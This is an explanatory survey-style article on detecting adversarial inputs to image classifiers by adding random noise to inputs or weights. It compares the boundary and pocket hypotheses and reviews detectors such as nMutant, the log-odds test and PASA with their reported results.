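# Detecting adversarial inputs with random noise on inputs, on weights and inside the network

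## What is a random-perturbation detector, and why might noise expose an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, show two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a person, but an image classifier labels one of them a piano. A random-perturbation detector tests for such inputs by running the model on the same input several times, changing something at random on each run, and measuring how the output changes. If the output changes in a way that is rare for clean inputs (those no attacker has altered), the detector flags the input as suspect. The random change can apply to the input (input noise), the network's learned parameters (weight noise), or the numbers that pass between its layers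 (activation noise).

Random noise can expose an adversarial input if the wrong label is less stable than a right one. Nothing in the definition of an adversarial input implies that it will be, and image classifiers tolerate a good deal of random noise, but researchers have offered two main reasons why it might be. One is that an adversarial input lies very close to the boundary between two classes, so a small random push carries it back. The other is that it sits in a small pocket of the wrong class, surrounded by the true class. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which attacks noise can catch.

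### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and they form the input to the next layer. Li and colleagues write the whole network, with L layers, as

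f(x) = φ_L(θ_L, … φ₂(θ₂, φ₁(θ₁, x)))

where θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and φᵢ for the function that the layer computes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of the network's error; after training they stay fixed. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Its lead over the runner-up is the margin.

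An image with n pixels is a point in n-dimensional space. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes a classifier as a decision boundary that divides this space into regions, one per class. On the boundary, two classes tie and the margin is zero. An attack moves a point from one region into another.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal account of such attacks on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length, or L₂ distance, such that x + r is still a valid image and the network assigns it to l. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found an r small enough to be hard to see. Later attacks also measure the size of a change by L₀, the number of pixels changed,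 or L∞, the largest change to any one pixel.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared these chosen changes with random ones. They attacked a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Chosen changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, made the network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3% of images.

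*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, w·x, to explain why adversarial shifts have more effect than random ones. An attacker who shifts each of n pixels by ε in the direction its weight favours changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their expected effect is zero, and if the weights are all about equally large, their typical effect is around εm√n. For a 784-pixel digit, the attacker's shift therefore changes the score about 28 times as much as a typical random shift of the same size. This is why noise usually doesn't change a correct label. Whether it changes an attacker's label depends on where the attack leaves the input relative to the decision boundary.

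### The attacks, and where they stop

Six attacks recur in tests of these detectors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, projects the result back to within a distance ε of the original.
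- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks pixels by their influence on the target class and changes a few of them, usually two at a time, until the label switches.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the change that minimises the sum of its own size and a penalty for failing to reach the target class.
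- EAD, the elastic-net attack, adds to the Carlini-Wagner objective a second cost, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

How far an attack goes past the boundary matters most for a detector. A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the label changes, and DeepFool is the clearest example. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how an attacker finds a change r that reaches the boundary and then uses 1.02r, so the input ends up 2% beyond it.

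The Carlini-Wagner attack can stop there or go on. Its penalty for target class t is

max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered input x′. With κ = 0, the value that Carlini and Wagner used by default, the penalty stops falling once the target class draws level with its strongest rival. With κ = 20 it goes on falling until the target class leads by 20. Attacks with a large κ are high-confidence attacks: they push the input well past the boundary, at the price of a larger and perhaps more visible change. FGSM and PGD fit neither description well. They work to a budget ε, and PGD uses that budget to raise the loss as far as it can, so the resulting margin depends on how generous the budget was.

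### Detection and its measures

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish detectors from defences in the strict sense. A defence should give the clean image and its altered version the same correct label, while a detector only has to decide whether an input is adversarial, so that the system can reject it. Detection is less demanding, and Aldahdooh and colleagues say researchers turned to it partly because attempts at correct classification had failed. Cao and Gong object that somebody still has to decide what to do with a flagged input, and a self-driving car cannot wait for a person to label a road sign. Their own method uses noise to correct the classification instead, by classifying many random points around the input and returning the majority label.

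Three numbers describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags; Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that fool the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Both rates are needed, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Most detectors compute a score and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also flags more clean ones. The AUROC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Because it averages over all thresholds, a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a working system needs.

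### The common recipe

A random-perturbation detector takes five decisions.

1. The place of the noise: the input, the weights or the activations.
2. Its distribution and size. Cao and Gong draw points uniformly from a small cube centred on the input. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, make mutants, randomly altered copies of the network. Performance on clean data limits the size in both cases. Cao and Gong take the largest cube that does not lower accuracy on clean validation images, and Wang and colleagues discard any mutant that keeps less than 90% of the original network's accuracy.
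3. The number of runs. More runs give a steadier estimate, and each one costs another pass through all or part of the network.
4. The statistic. The simplest is the label change rate, the share of perturbed runs whose predicted class differs from the unperturbed prediction. It discards most of the information in the output, because a run in which the margin nearly vanished counts the same as one in which nothing happened. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use the logits instead and average the change in the gap between the predicted class and each of the others.
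5. The threshold. The defender can set it from clean inputs alone, by choosing the value that a fixed small share of them exceeds. Roth and colleagues give 1% as an example of such a share, and set a separate threshold for each pair of classes.

### The boundary hypothesis

Wang and colleagues base their detector on the idea that most adversarial inputs end up near the decision boundary, because attacks try to change the input as little as possible. A slight random shift of the boundary is then enough to put these inputs on the other side. The same reasoning applies if the input moves instead of the boundary.

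A linear classifier with two classes makes the argument exact. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with one class where s is positive and the other where it is negative. The size of the score, |s|, is the margin, and the distance from x to the boundary is |s|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Now add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The new score is s(x) + w·η. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so w·η has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label flips when w·η has the opposite sign to s(x) and exceeds it in size, which happens with probability

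Φ( −|s| / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The flip probability depends only on the distance to the boundary, measured in units of the noise. The table sets ‖w‖ = 1 and works through three inputs at two noise sizes.

| Input | Margin | Flips at σ = 1 | Flips at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial, minimum-distance | 0.2 | 42% | 46% |
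| Adversarial, high-confidence | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

At σ = 1, a crude detector can separate the clean input from the minimum-distance adversarial one. If it runs each input ten times and flags any whose label flips at least once, it flags the adversarial input 99.6% of the time and the clean one 1.3% of the time. Doubling the noise makes the contrast much worse, because the clean input's flip rate rises fiftyfold while the adversarial input's rate, already close to 50%, barely rises.

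Real networks are not linear, but the formula still describes them approximately. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses it in reverse, to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If a share μ of noisy copies of an image are misclassified and the boundary is flat, it lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 dimensions. At the same σ, a typical noisy copy of one lies 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far as the boundary. Ford and colleagues estimated the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error for several image classifiers, and most test images fell near the predicted line. The fit is looser for single images. In one CIFAR-10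 example, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081 and their attack found one at 0.159. In an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the formula predicted 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189.

The formula contains no term for whether an attacker altered the input, which is a problem for a detector. A clean input with a margin of 1 flips in 16% of runs, and the ten-run rule flags it 82% of the time. The label change rate measures closeness to the boundary, and ambiguous clean images are close to it too. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with 500 mutants, in which they had changed the activation status of 5% of the neurons. Correctly classified test images had an average label change rate of 3.9%. Unaltered test images that the network got wrong had a rate of 32.5%, higher than the 27.7% for Carlini-Wagner inputs. Wang and colleagues define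 every misclassified sample as adversarial, so they count flagging these images as a success. Under the narrower definition, which requires an attacker, these flags are false positives, although an alarm on an image that the network gets wrong is still useful.

A more serious difficulty is that the high-confidence input in the table, with a margin of 4, flips less often than the clean input, so a detector that looks for frequent flips would rank it as safer. An attacker who knows about the detector only has to raise κ to evade it. If a detector does catch high-confidence attacks, something other than closeness to the boundary must explain why.

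There is direct evidence that closeness to the decision boundary is not the full explanation. Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary for clean CIFAR-10 images and their PGD versions. The PGD inputs were farther away on average, 0.37 against 0.27, and Roth and colleagues conclude that distance to the boundary cannot be what makes adversarial inputs detectable. Their detector still flagged 95% of PGD inputs on their standard test network, because it measures the direction in which noise moves the logits rather than counting flips. Wang and colleagues' own figures also only partly fit their explanation. Of the attacks they tested, Carlini-Wagner is the most focused on keeping changes small, so its inputs should flip most often. On MNIST they flipped least often, while the flip rate for FGSM, which does not search for the smallest change, reached 54.5%.

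How close an input is to a decision boundary also depends on where one measures the distance. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that genuine images are often very close to a boundary in pixel space, which makes distance a poor test there. In feature space, the space of activations that a network computes from the image, one clean image was 2.494 from the nearest boundary and its adversarial version was 0.0001 away. A simple threshold on this distance caught every adversarial input in the dataset studied. This result comes from one dataset and involved no noise, but it gives a reason to think that noise on the activations may behave differently from noise on the pixels.

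### The pocket hypothesis

In an older rival account, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a clean image rarely finds. They offered this to explain why people don't come across adversarial inputs by accident. It also supports using noise for detection, because if a pocket is small and the true class surrounds it, a random step from inside the pocket will usually land in the true class.

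The clearest support comes from an experiment by Cao and Gong, who used three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack to get one MNIST image of a zero misclassified as each of the nine other digits. They then classified 10,000 random points around each adversarial image, sampled from a cube that allowed every pixel to move by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the majority of these points were classified as zero, the true label, as were nearly all the points around the clean image.

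Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial inputs lie near the boundary, but closeness to a flat boundary cannot explain why most noisy copies were assigned the true class. With symmetric noise, the flip probability in the formula above approaches 50% as the margin shrinks but never exceeds it. The majority for the true class suggests that the boundary curves around the input. However, Cao and Gong kept all pixel values between 0 and 1, and MNIST images are almost entirely pure black and pure white. Noise can only brighten a black pixel and only darken a white one, so the noisy copies are greyer on average than the original. That shift might carry a majority across even a flat boundary, which weakens the evidence for a curved one. The evidence is also limited because the experiment used only a single digit.

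Roth and colleagues found a milder version of the same geometry on CIFAR-10. They plotted the probability of the true class on flat slices of input space, each containing the clean image, its PGD version and a random direction, and averaged over many random directions. On average, the adversarial image sat in a cone-shaped region bordered by the true class. Adding noise to the adversarial image raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but never made it the highest. Noise therefore did not restore the correct label, whereas it had for Cao and Gong's digit. The two experiments used different datasets, attacks and noise, and any of these could explain the different results.

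*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that Szegedy and colleagues compared the pockets to rational numbers, scattered densely among the reals, but gave no mechanism by which training would create such a strange decision rule. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), later work rejected the idea of small regions and held that adversarial inputs span large, high-dimensional ones. This fits Ford and colleagues' pictures of slices through input space, where the error that an attack found and the error that random noise found belonged to one connected region that looked like a half-space.

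Those slices are centred on clean images, however, whereas a detector depends on the shape of the region around the adversarial image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly how networks behave along straight lines through an input and found markedly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. A network can therefore appear flat when tested with random noise and still bend along the line that the attacker follows. Neither hypothesis is likely to be right for every network and attack, and a region can be a thin wedge, close to flat on one side and narrow across.

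In the linear model, an input's margin is proportional to its distance from the boundary, so a high-confidence input must be far from the boundary and hard to flip. In a curved region this need not hold, and the wrong class may lead by a wide margin at a point where the true class is still a short step away in most directions. Noise could then expose a high-confidence adversarial input, provided that it is large enough to reach beyond the wrong class's region. Cao and Gong describe the limits on the noise's size in terms of a cube around the input. If the cube around an adversarial input is too small, it never meets the region of the true class. If the cube around a clean input is too large, it includes regions where the label is wrong. An attack that goes deeper into the wrong region therefore forces the defender to use larger noise, which produces more false positives.

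## How do detectors that add noise to the input work?

These detectors add noise to the image and leave the network unchanged. The simplest need only the network's labels or scores, so a defender can use them with a model that someone else trained. The detectors differ mainly in whether they measure label flips, shifts in the logits, drops in confidence or changes in gradients.

### Counting label changes

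*Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector called nMutant. It makes small random changes to an image, leaves the network as it is, and scores the image by how often the network's label changes, which is called the label change rate. The changes imitate those in real photographs, such as different lighting or a small rectangle blocking part of the view. The name comes from software testing, where engineers make small random changes to a program and see what breaks.

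To check that this rate separates clean from adversarial inputs, Wang and colleagues made 1,000 mutations of each of 500 MNIST images. At the smallest step size, 1, the label changed in 0.13% of runs for clean images, 4.9% for FGSM inputs and 10.4% for Carlini-Wagner inputs. At a step size of 10, the rates were 6.3%, 19.3% and 27.1%. The ratio of the Carlini-Wagner rate to the clean rate fell from about 80 to about 4, much as expected under the linear model when noise grows. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, where even the smallest mutations changed the label in up to 24% of runs for clean images, compared with 54% to 69% for adversarial ones.

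Their explanation is a version of the pocket hypothesis, in which correctly classified points far outnumber misclassified ones in any small region. The CIFAR-10 rates above 50% fit this explanation, since 50% is the maximum for symmetric noise at a flat boundary between two classes. But lighting changes aren't symmetric and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A thousand runs per image would be too slow in use, so nMutant stops as soon as it has enough evidence. After n runs with c label changes, it computes the ratio

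p₁ᶜ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ / p₀ᶜ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

where p₀ is a label change rate typical of clean images and p₁ is a somewhat higher one. The ratio measures how much better the higher rate explains the count. With both error rates set to 5%, nMutant flags the image when the ratio reaches 19, passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise makes another copy. It needed about 33 runs per image on MNIST and 47 on CIFAR-10. The 5% applies only to the question of whether this image's label change rate is high. It says nothing about how often a high rate means an attack.

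In its most sensitive setting, nMutant flagged 97% of Carlini-Wagner inputs, 95% of JSMA inputs and 81% of FGSM inputs on MNIST, along with 3.6% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 77% of JSMA inputs, 71% of FGSM inputs and 57% of Carlini-Wagner inputs, with a false positive rate of 2%. The 57% is surprisingly low, because Carlini-Wagner inputs flipped in 54% of runs on average, more than twice the rate nMutant tests for. A sizeable share must have flipped rarely while others flipped nearly always, so the average flip rate doesn't predict detection well. nMutant also flagged 89% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified without any attack, a higher share than for any of the attacks.

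### The log-odds test

Logits move under noise even when the label stays put, and Roth and colleagues built their test on that movement. They write the last layer of the network as f_y(x) = w_y·φ(x). Here φ(x) is the feature vector, the list of activations that enter the last layer, and w_y is the weight vector for class y. If the network predicts y, and z is some other class, the pairwise log-odds are

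f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x) = (w_z − w_y)·φ(x)

The name reflects the fact that a difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. It is negative for every z, since y has the highest logit. Adding noise η changes it by

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x) = (w_z − w_y)·(φ(x + η) − φ(x))

and a positive value means that z has gained on y.

Some classes gain on others for innocent reasons. A noisy dog may look a little more like a cat without any attacker's help, and how much more depends on the pair. Roth and colleagues therefore standardise each pair separately. They add noise to clean training images of class y, record the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of the changes, and convert each new change into a z-score:

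ḡ_{y,z}(x, η) = (g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}) / σ_{y,z}

Averaging over many noise draws gives ḡ_{y,z}(x). The test flags the image if this average reaches its threshold τ_{y,z} for at least one class, that is, if

max over z ≠ y of [ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}] ≥ 0

Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with logits of 9 for dog, 7 for cat and 1 for truck, and noise changes these on average to 8, 7.5 and 1.5. Cat and truck both gain 1.5 on dog. If cat typically gains 0.6 on clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z-score is 3. If truck typically gains 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 0.6. With both thresholds at 2, only cat's z-score is high enough to flag the image. A detector that counts label flips could miss the image, since the label may remain "dog" in every noisy copy.

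The same scores suggest the true class. The simplest correction picks the class that exceeds its threshold by the most, here cat, and keeps the original label if no class exceeds its threshold. Roth and colleagues got better results from a second step, especially when several classes were well above their thresholds. For each predicted class, they trained a small logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to predict the true class from all the z-scores. This step needs adversarial images for training, and they generated theirs with PGD. They also used adversarial images to set the thresholds, choosing the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate on held-out data with a false positive rate below 1%.

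### Why noise should pull the features back

The theoretical argument starts with a hypothetical attacker who can edit the features directly. The log-odds between the true class y* and a wrong class z depend only on how far the features lie along the direction w_z − w_{y*}, so the best attack moves the features in that direction, with no movement at right angles to it.

A real attacker can only edit pixels. The gradient that guides the attack is the product of the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and the transpose of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. While the true class is well ahead, the first factor is almost exactly the weight difference between the two classes. Each gradient step therefore approximates the pixel change that would push the features in that direction. Roth and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that attacks moved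 the features much farther than random noise of about the same size did, and that the movement lined up much better with the weight difference.

Roth and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's change Δx is overfitted to the particular image x*. Adding noise η to the adversarial image gives x* + Δx + η, which is the same as adding Δx to the noisy clean image x* + η. The attacker didn't tune Δx for that noisy image. If the conjecture is right, Δx should therefore work less well there, and the features should move part of the way back towards the true class. No attack has shifted the features of a clean image, so noise should move them in no consistent direction.

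The adversarial cone, a cone-shaped region that Roth and colleagues found around adversarial images, is the same idea in input space. If an attack works only within a narrow range of angles, a random sideways step will tend to leave that range. The true class is the most likely to gain from such a step because the adversarial image is so close to its original. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

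This mechanism requires a nonlinear network. In a linear classifier, noise doesn't shift the score on average, so the log-odds test couldn't detect even a minimum-distance attack whose label flips often. Unlike a flip counter, which detects weaker attacks more easily, the test works better against stronger ones. When Roth and colleagues weakened their attacks by lowering the budget or randomly deleting parts of the perturbation, detection rates fell. This would make sense if a stronger attack leaves a larger displacement for noise to undo. They left open which architectures produce cones and why.

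### What the log-odds test caught in 2019

The main experiments used 20-step PGD attacks with the smallest limit on the change per pixel that still let them fool the networks on almost every image. This limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The noise was drawn from uniform, Bernoulli (two-valued) and Gaussian distributions at several sizes, with 256 draws for each combination of distribution and size. The detector's decision was the majority vote across these combinations.

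| Dataset | Network | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

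The correction step also raised the WideResNet's accuracy on PGD inputs from 2.6% to 92.7%, with 96.0% accuracy on clean images. With adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, a version of the same network reached 55.2% on PGD inputs and 87.3% on clean ones.

Results were weaker on an unfamiliar attack. On the 7-layer network, the test flagged 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner inputs, but its false positive rate rose to 4.8%, and accuracy on the attacked images after correction was 77.9%. The repeated runs make the test slow, but Roth and colleagues report that using only the best type and size of noise, with fewer draws, made it about ten times faster without a large loss of performance.

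### Adding a test without noise

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, returned to the size of the change. Their first criterion adds Gaussian noise ε to the input and computes

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + ε)‖₁

where h(x) is the list of class probabilities and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A large Δ marks the input as adversarial. They kept the noise small enough to leave predictions on clean images almost unchanged, which meant a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

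They tested this criterion on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101. They describe the separation between clean and adversarial images as perfect when the attacker ignored the detector, although their plot shows only the middle 40% of images. They then let the attacker add the expected value of Δ to the loss that the attack minimises. After about 100 steps, Δ for the adversarial images overlapped with the clean range, and it then fell below that range. The attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that noise could no longer move them out of it.

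That depth is unusual, because theoretical work that Yu and colleagues cite suggests that in high dimensions a natural image almost always lies close to the boundary with any other class. Random noise rarely pushes the image in the direction of a nearby boundary, but an attacker can use a gradient to find that direction. A clean image should therefore be stable under noise and yet easy to attack.

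The second criterion checks for this by attacking the input with PGD and counting the steps until the label changes. The detector does this twice, aiming once at a randomly chosen class and once at any class other than the predicted one. A clean image should need few steps, while an adversarial image far past the boundary should need many. The detector rejects an input if Δ or either step count is too high. The second criterion therefore treats being near a boundary as a sign that an input is clean, whereas the boundary hypothesis treats it as a sign that the input is adversarial. The two ideas are compatible, because an adversarial image just past the boundary passes the second criterion but should fail the first.

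An attacker who tries to satisfy both criteria faces a trade-off. Yu and colleagues had PGD optimise against the whole detector at different learning rates, with each criterion's threshold set to allow 20% false positives. At a low learning rate, the noise criterion alone caught 58.5% of the attacks and the targeted step count alone caught 20.5%. At a high learning rate, the noise criterion caught 6.6% and the step count 72.4%. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector and could change each pixel by at most 0.03, the combined test caught 97.6% of PGD inputs at 5% false positives.

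The second criterion is slow to compute. The noise check took 0.07 seconds per clean ImageNet image, while the whole test took about 5 seconds. The detector also relies on assumptions that failed on CIFAR-10, where the network tolerated noise of only 0.01 and clean images were comparatively far from the boundary. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where those assumptions don't hold.

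### How far the noise must reach

All of these tests depend on clean inputs being stable under noise, which is a property of the classifier rather than of the images. An appendix to *PixelDefend* (2017) shows this with a deliberately contrived classifier. It is built from a CIFAR-10 network with 92.0% accuracy on clean images and 87.3% on randomly perturbed ones. The new classifier returns the network's label unless a separate model of natural images assigns the input a low probability, in which case it returns a random label. This happens for 175 of 10,000 clean test images and 9,874 of the noisy ones, so the new classifier's accuracy is about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. A detector that counts how often noise changes this classifier's label would flag nearly every input.

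A defender can improve this stability by training the classifier on noisy images, as Huang, Wang and Wang (2019) did in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*. Their detector measures the relative drop in the predicted class's probability,

r = (F(x)[c] − F(x + η)[c]) / F(x)[c]

where F(x)[c] is the probability that the network gives its predicted class c. It repeats the measurement m times, 50 in their main calculation, and summarises the results by 17 quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% point. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, then decides whether the pattern looks adversarial. It learns from examples of both kinds, so the method needs sample attacks, though it needs no access to the protected network's weights.

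Huang and colleagues also worked out how large the noise should be. A straight line from the clean image to its adversarial version has to cross the boundary somewhere, so the adversarial image is never farther from the boundary than the length of the attacker's change, ‖δ‖. If the boundary is flat, a noisy copy crosses back with probability at least 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/σ). For at least one of m copies to cross with a probability of about 63% or more, it is enough that

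‖δ‖ ≤ σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m)

With m = 50 and σ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, detection stayed steady up to roughly that distortion and then declined. The bound guarantees a crossing of the decision boundary, but detection can also work without one, because the predicted class can become less probable and still remain the most likely.

Without noise training, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.986 to 0.998 on MNIST, 0.928 to 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.869 to 0.919 on ImageNet. At a 5% false positive rate, noise training raised the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner inputs on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 98.7%, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 3%. High-confidence attacks were harder to detect. A detector trained on a different attack caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner inputs, whose average confidence was 0.73, but 83.7% when the attack raised the average to 0.97.

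### One noisy copy and several gradients

The methods so far gain precision by repeating the noise. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a single noisy copy, in which at most three pixels change, and gets more information from it. It builds on the finding from the log-odds test that noise shifts an adversarial input's features in a particular direction.

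For a given image and class, the detector takes one small FGSM step and records the direction in which the network's internal features move. It does this for the input, the noisy copy, and a reference image, which is the clean image of the predicted class whose features are closest to the input's. If the input is clean, all three directions should be similar. If it is adversarial, the noise should noticeably change its direction, which should also differ from the reference image's. The detector measures the three pairwise angles for each of the four most probable classes and passes them to a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on clean and adversarial examples.

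Across five attacks, the average AUROC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. Using five noisy copies instead of one barely improved the results. Noise accounts for only part of the performance, because the comparison between the input and the reference image involves no noise, and leaving out any of the three angles lowered performance. The detector needs fewer runs, but it also needs twelve gradient computations, a store of clean images and access to the network's internals.

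Wu and colleagues compared their method with the noise criterion of Yu and colleagues, limited to one noise draw. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the criterion's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.69, barely above chance for most attacks. Yu and colleagues had reported near-perfect separation. Some of the gap arises because one draw gives a noisy estimate. Another possible reason is that a large change under noise doesn't always mean the input is adversarial.

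### When clean inputs react more than adversarial ones

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) found that Gaussian noise can change the logits more for clean inputs than for adversarial ones, whereas earlier detectors rely on the opposite. Measured by the total change in the logits, clean images changed more on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, while adversarial inputs changed more on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the logits changed least for adversarial images made with the largest perturbation budgets.

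They explain this by where the images lie. In this account, clean digits are simple and sit firmly inside their class, so only the adversarial ones are easy to disturb. Clean photographs lie near boundaries, and noise moves them a long way in the network's feature space. Strong attacks move photographs into regions unlike anything in the training data and far from any boundary, where more noise makes little difference. Part of the evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the networks' features, in which adversarial digits mix with clean ones while adversarial CIFAR-10 images mostly lie apart. Such maps distort distances, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

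A simpler explanation for some of the reversal is the size of the noise. Earlier designers chose noise that clean images could withstand, whereas Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise that best separated clean images from adversarial ones. On ImageNet, its standard deviation was 35% of the range of pixel values, compared with 10% for Yu and colleagues. Noise that strong can disrupt the model's output on a clean image while leaving an adversarial image in the wrong class if it is far from the decision boundary.

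Their detector, PASA, combines the logit change with a change in attribution, a score for how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It computes attributions with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the input. The detector flags an image if either change crosses its threshold. Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with the noise criterion of Yu and colleagues on an ImageNet ResNet, using PGD with 40 steps and BIM with 10. BIM is a close relative of PGD that starts from the clean image. The table gives the AUROC at four budgets.

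| Attack | Budget | Noise criterion of Yu and colleagues | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 8/255 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| BIM | 16/255 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| BIM | 32/255 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| BIM | 64/255 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| PGD | 32/255 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 64/255 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that the clean image changed more than the adversarial one in 98% of pairs, so a detector that flagged small changes would have scored 0.98. In the noise criterion's results for BIM on a single network and dataset, inputs from weak attacks changed more than clean ones and inputs from strong attacks changed less, so the type of image can't be the whole explanation.

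Adversarial inputs are therefore likely to react more to noise than clean inputs when the attack stops soon after the label changes, the noise is mild and the classifier handles noisy images well. They are likely to react less when the attack uses a large budget to widen the margin, or when the noise is strong enough to upset clean images. Measuring the reaction in probabilities can make it look smaller still, because once the wrong class has a probability close to 1, its logit can fall a good deal before the probability changes much.

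PASA also has the problem of choosing whether to flag unusually small or unusually large changes under noise. Bhusal and colleagues call it unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images, but they chose the noise level by how well it detected adversarial ones, and in the table it does worse than chance against the two weakest BIM attacks. Flagging both kinds of change would cover both cases, but it would produce false positives at both ends of the clean range. It could also miss attacks of intermediate strength, where the change may be about as large as a clean image's. The log-odds test has less of this problem because it measures which class gains under noise, but Bhusal and colleagues point out that it needs more than 2,000 noisy copies per image and that a later attack bypassed it.

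## How do detectors that perturb the model's weights work?

Weight-noise detectors randomly change the network's weights and leave the image unchanged. Each altered copy of the network, called a mutant, has slightly different decision boundaries, and the detector counts how many mutants label the image differently from the original network. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) illustrates the principle by gradually changing the last layer's weights while keeping the input fixed. The margin shrinks until it reaches zero and the label flips, so inputs with small margins tend to flip first.

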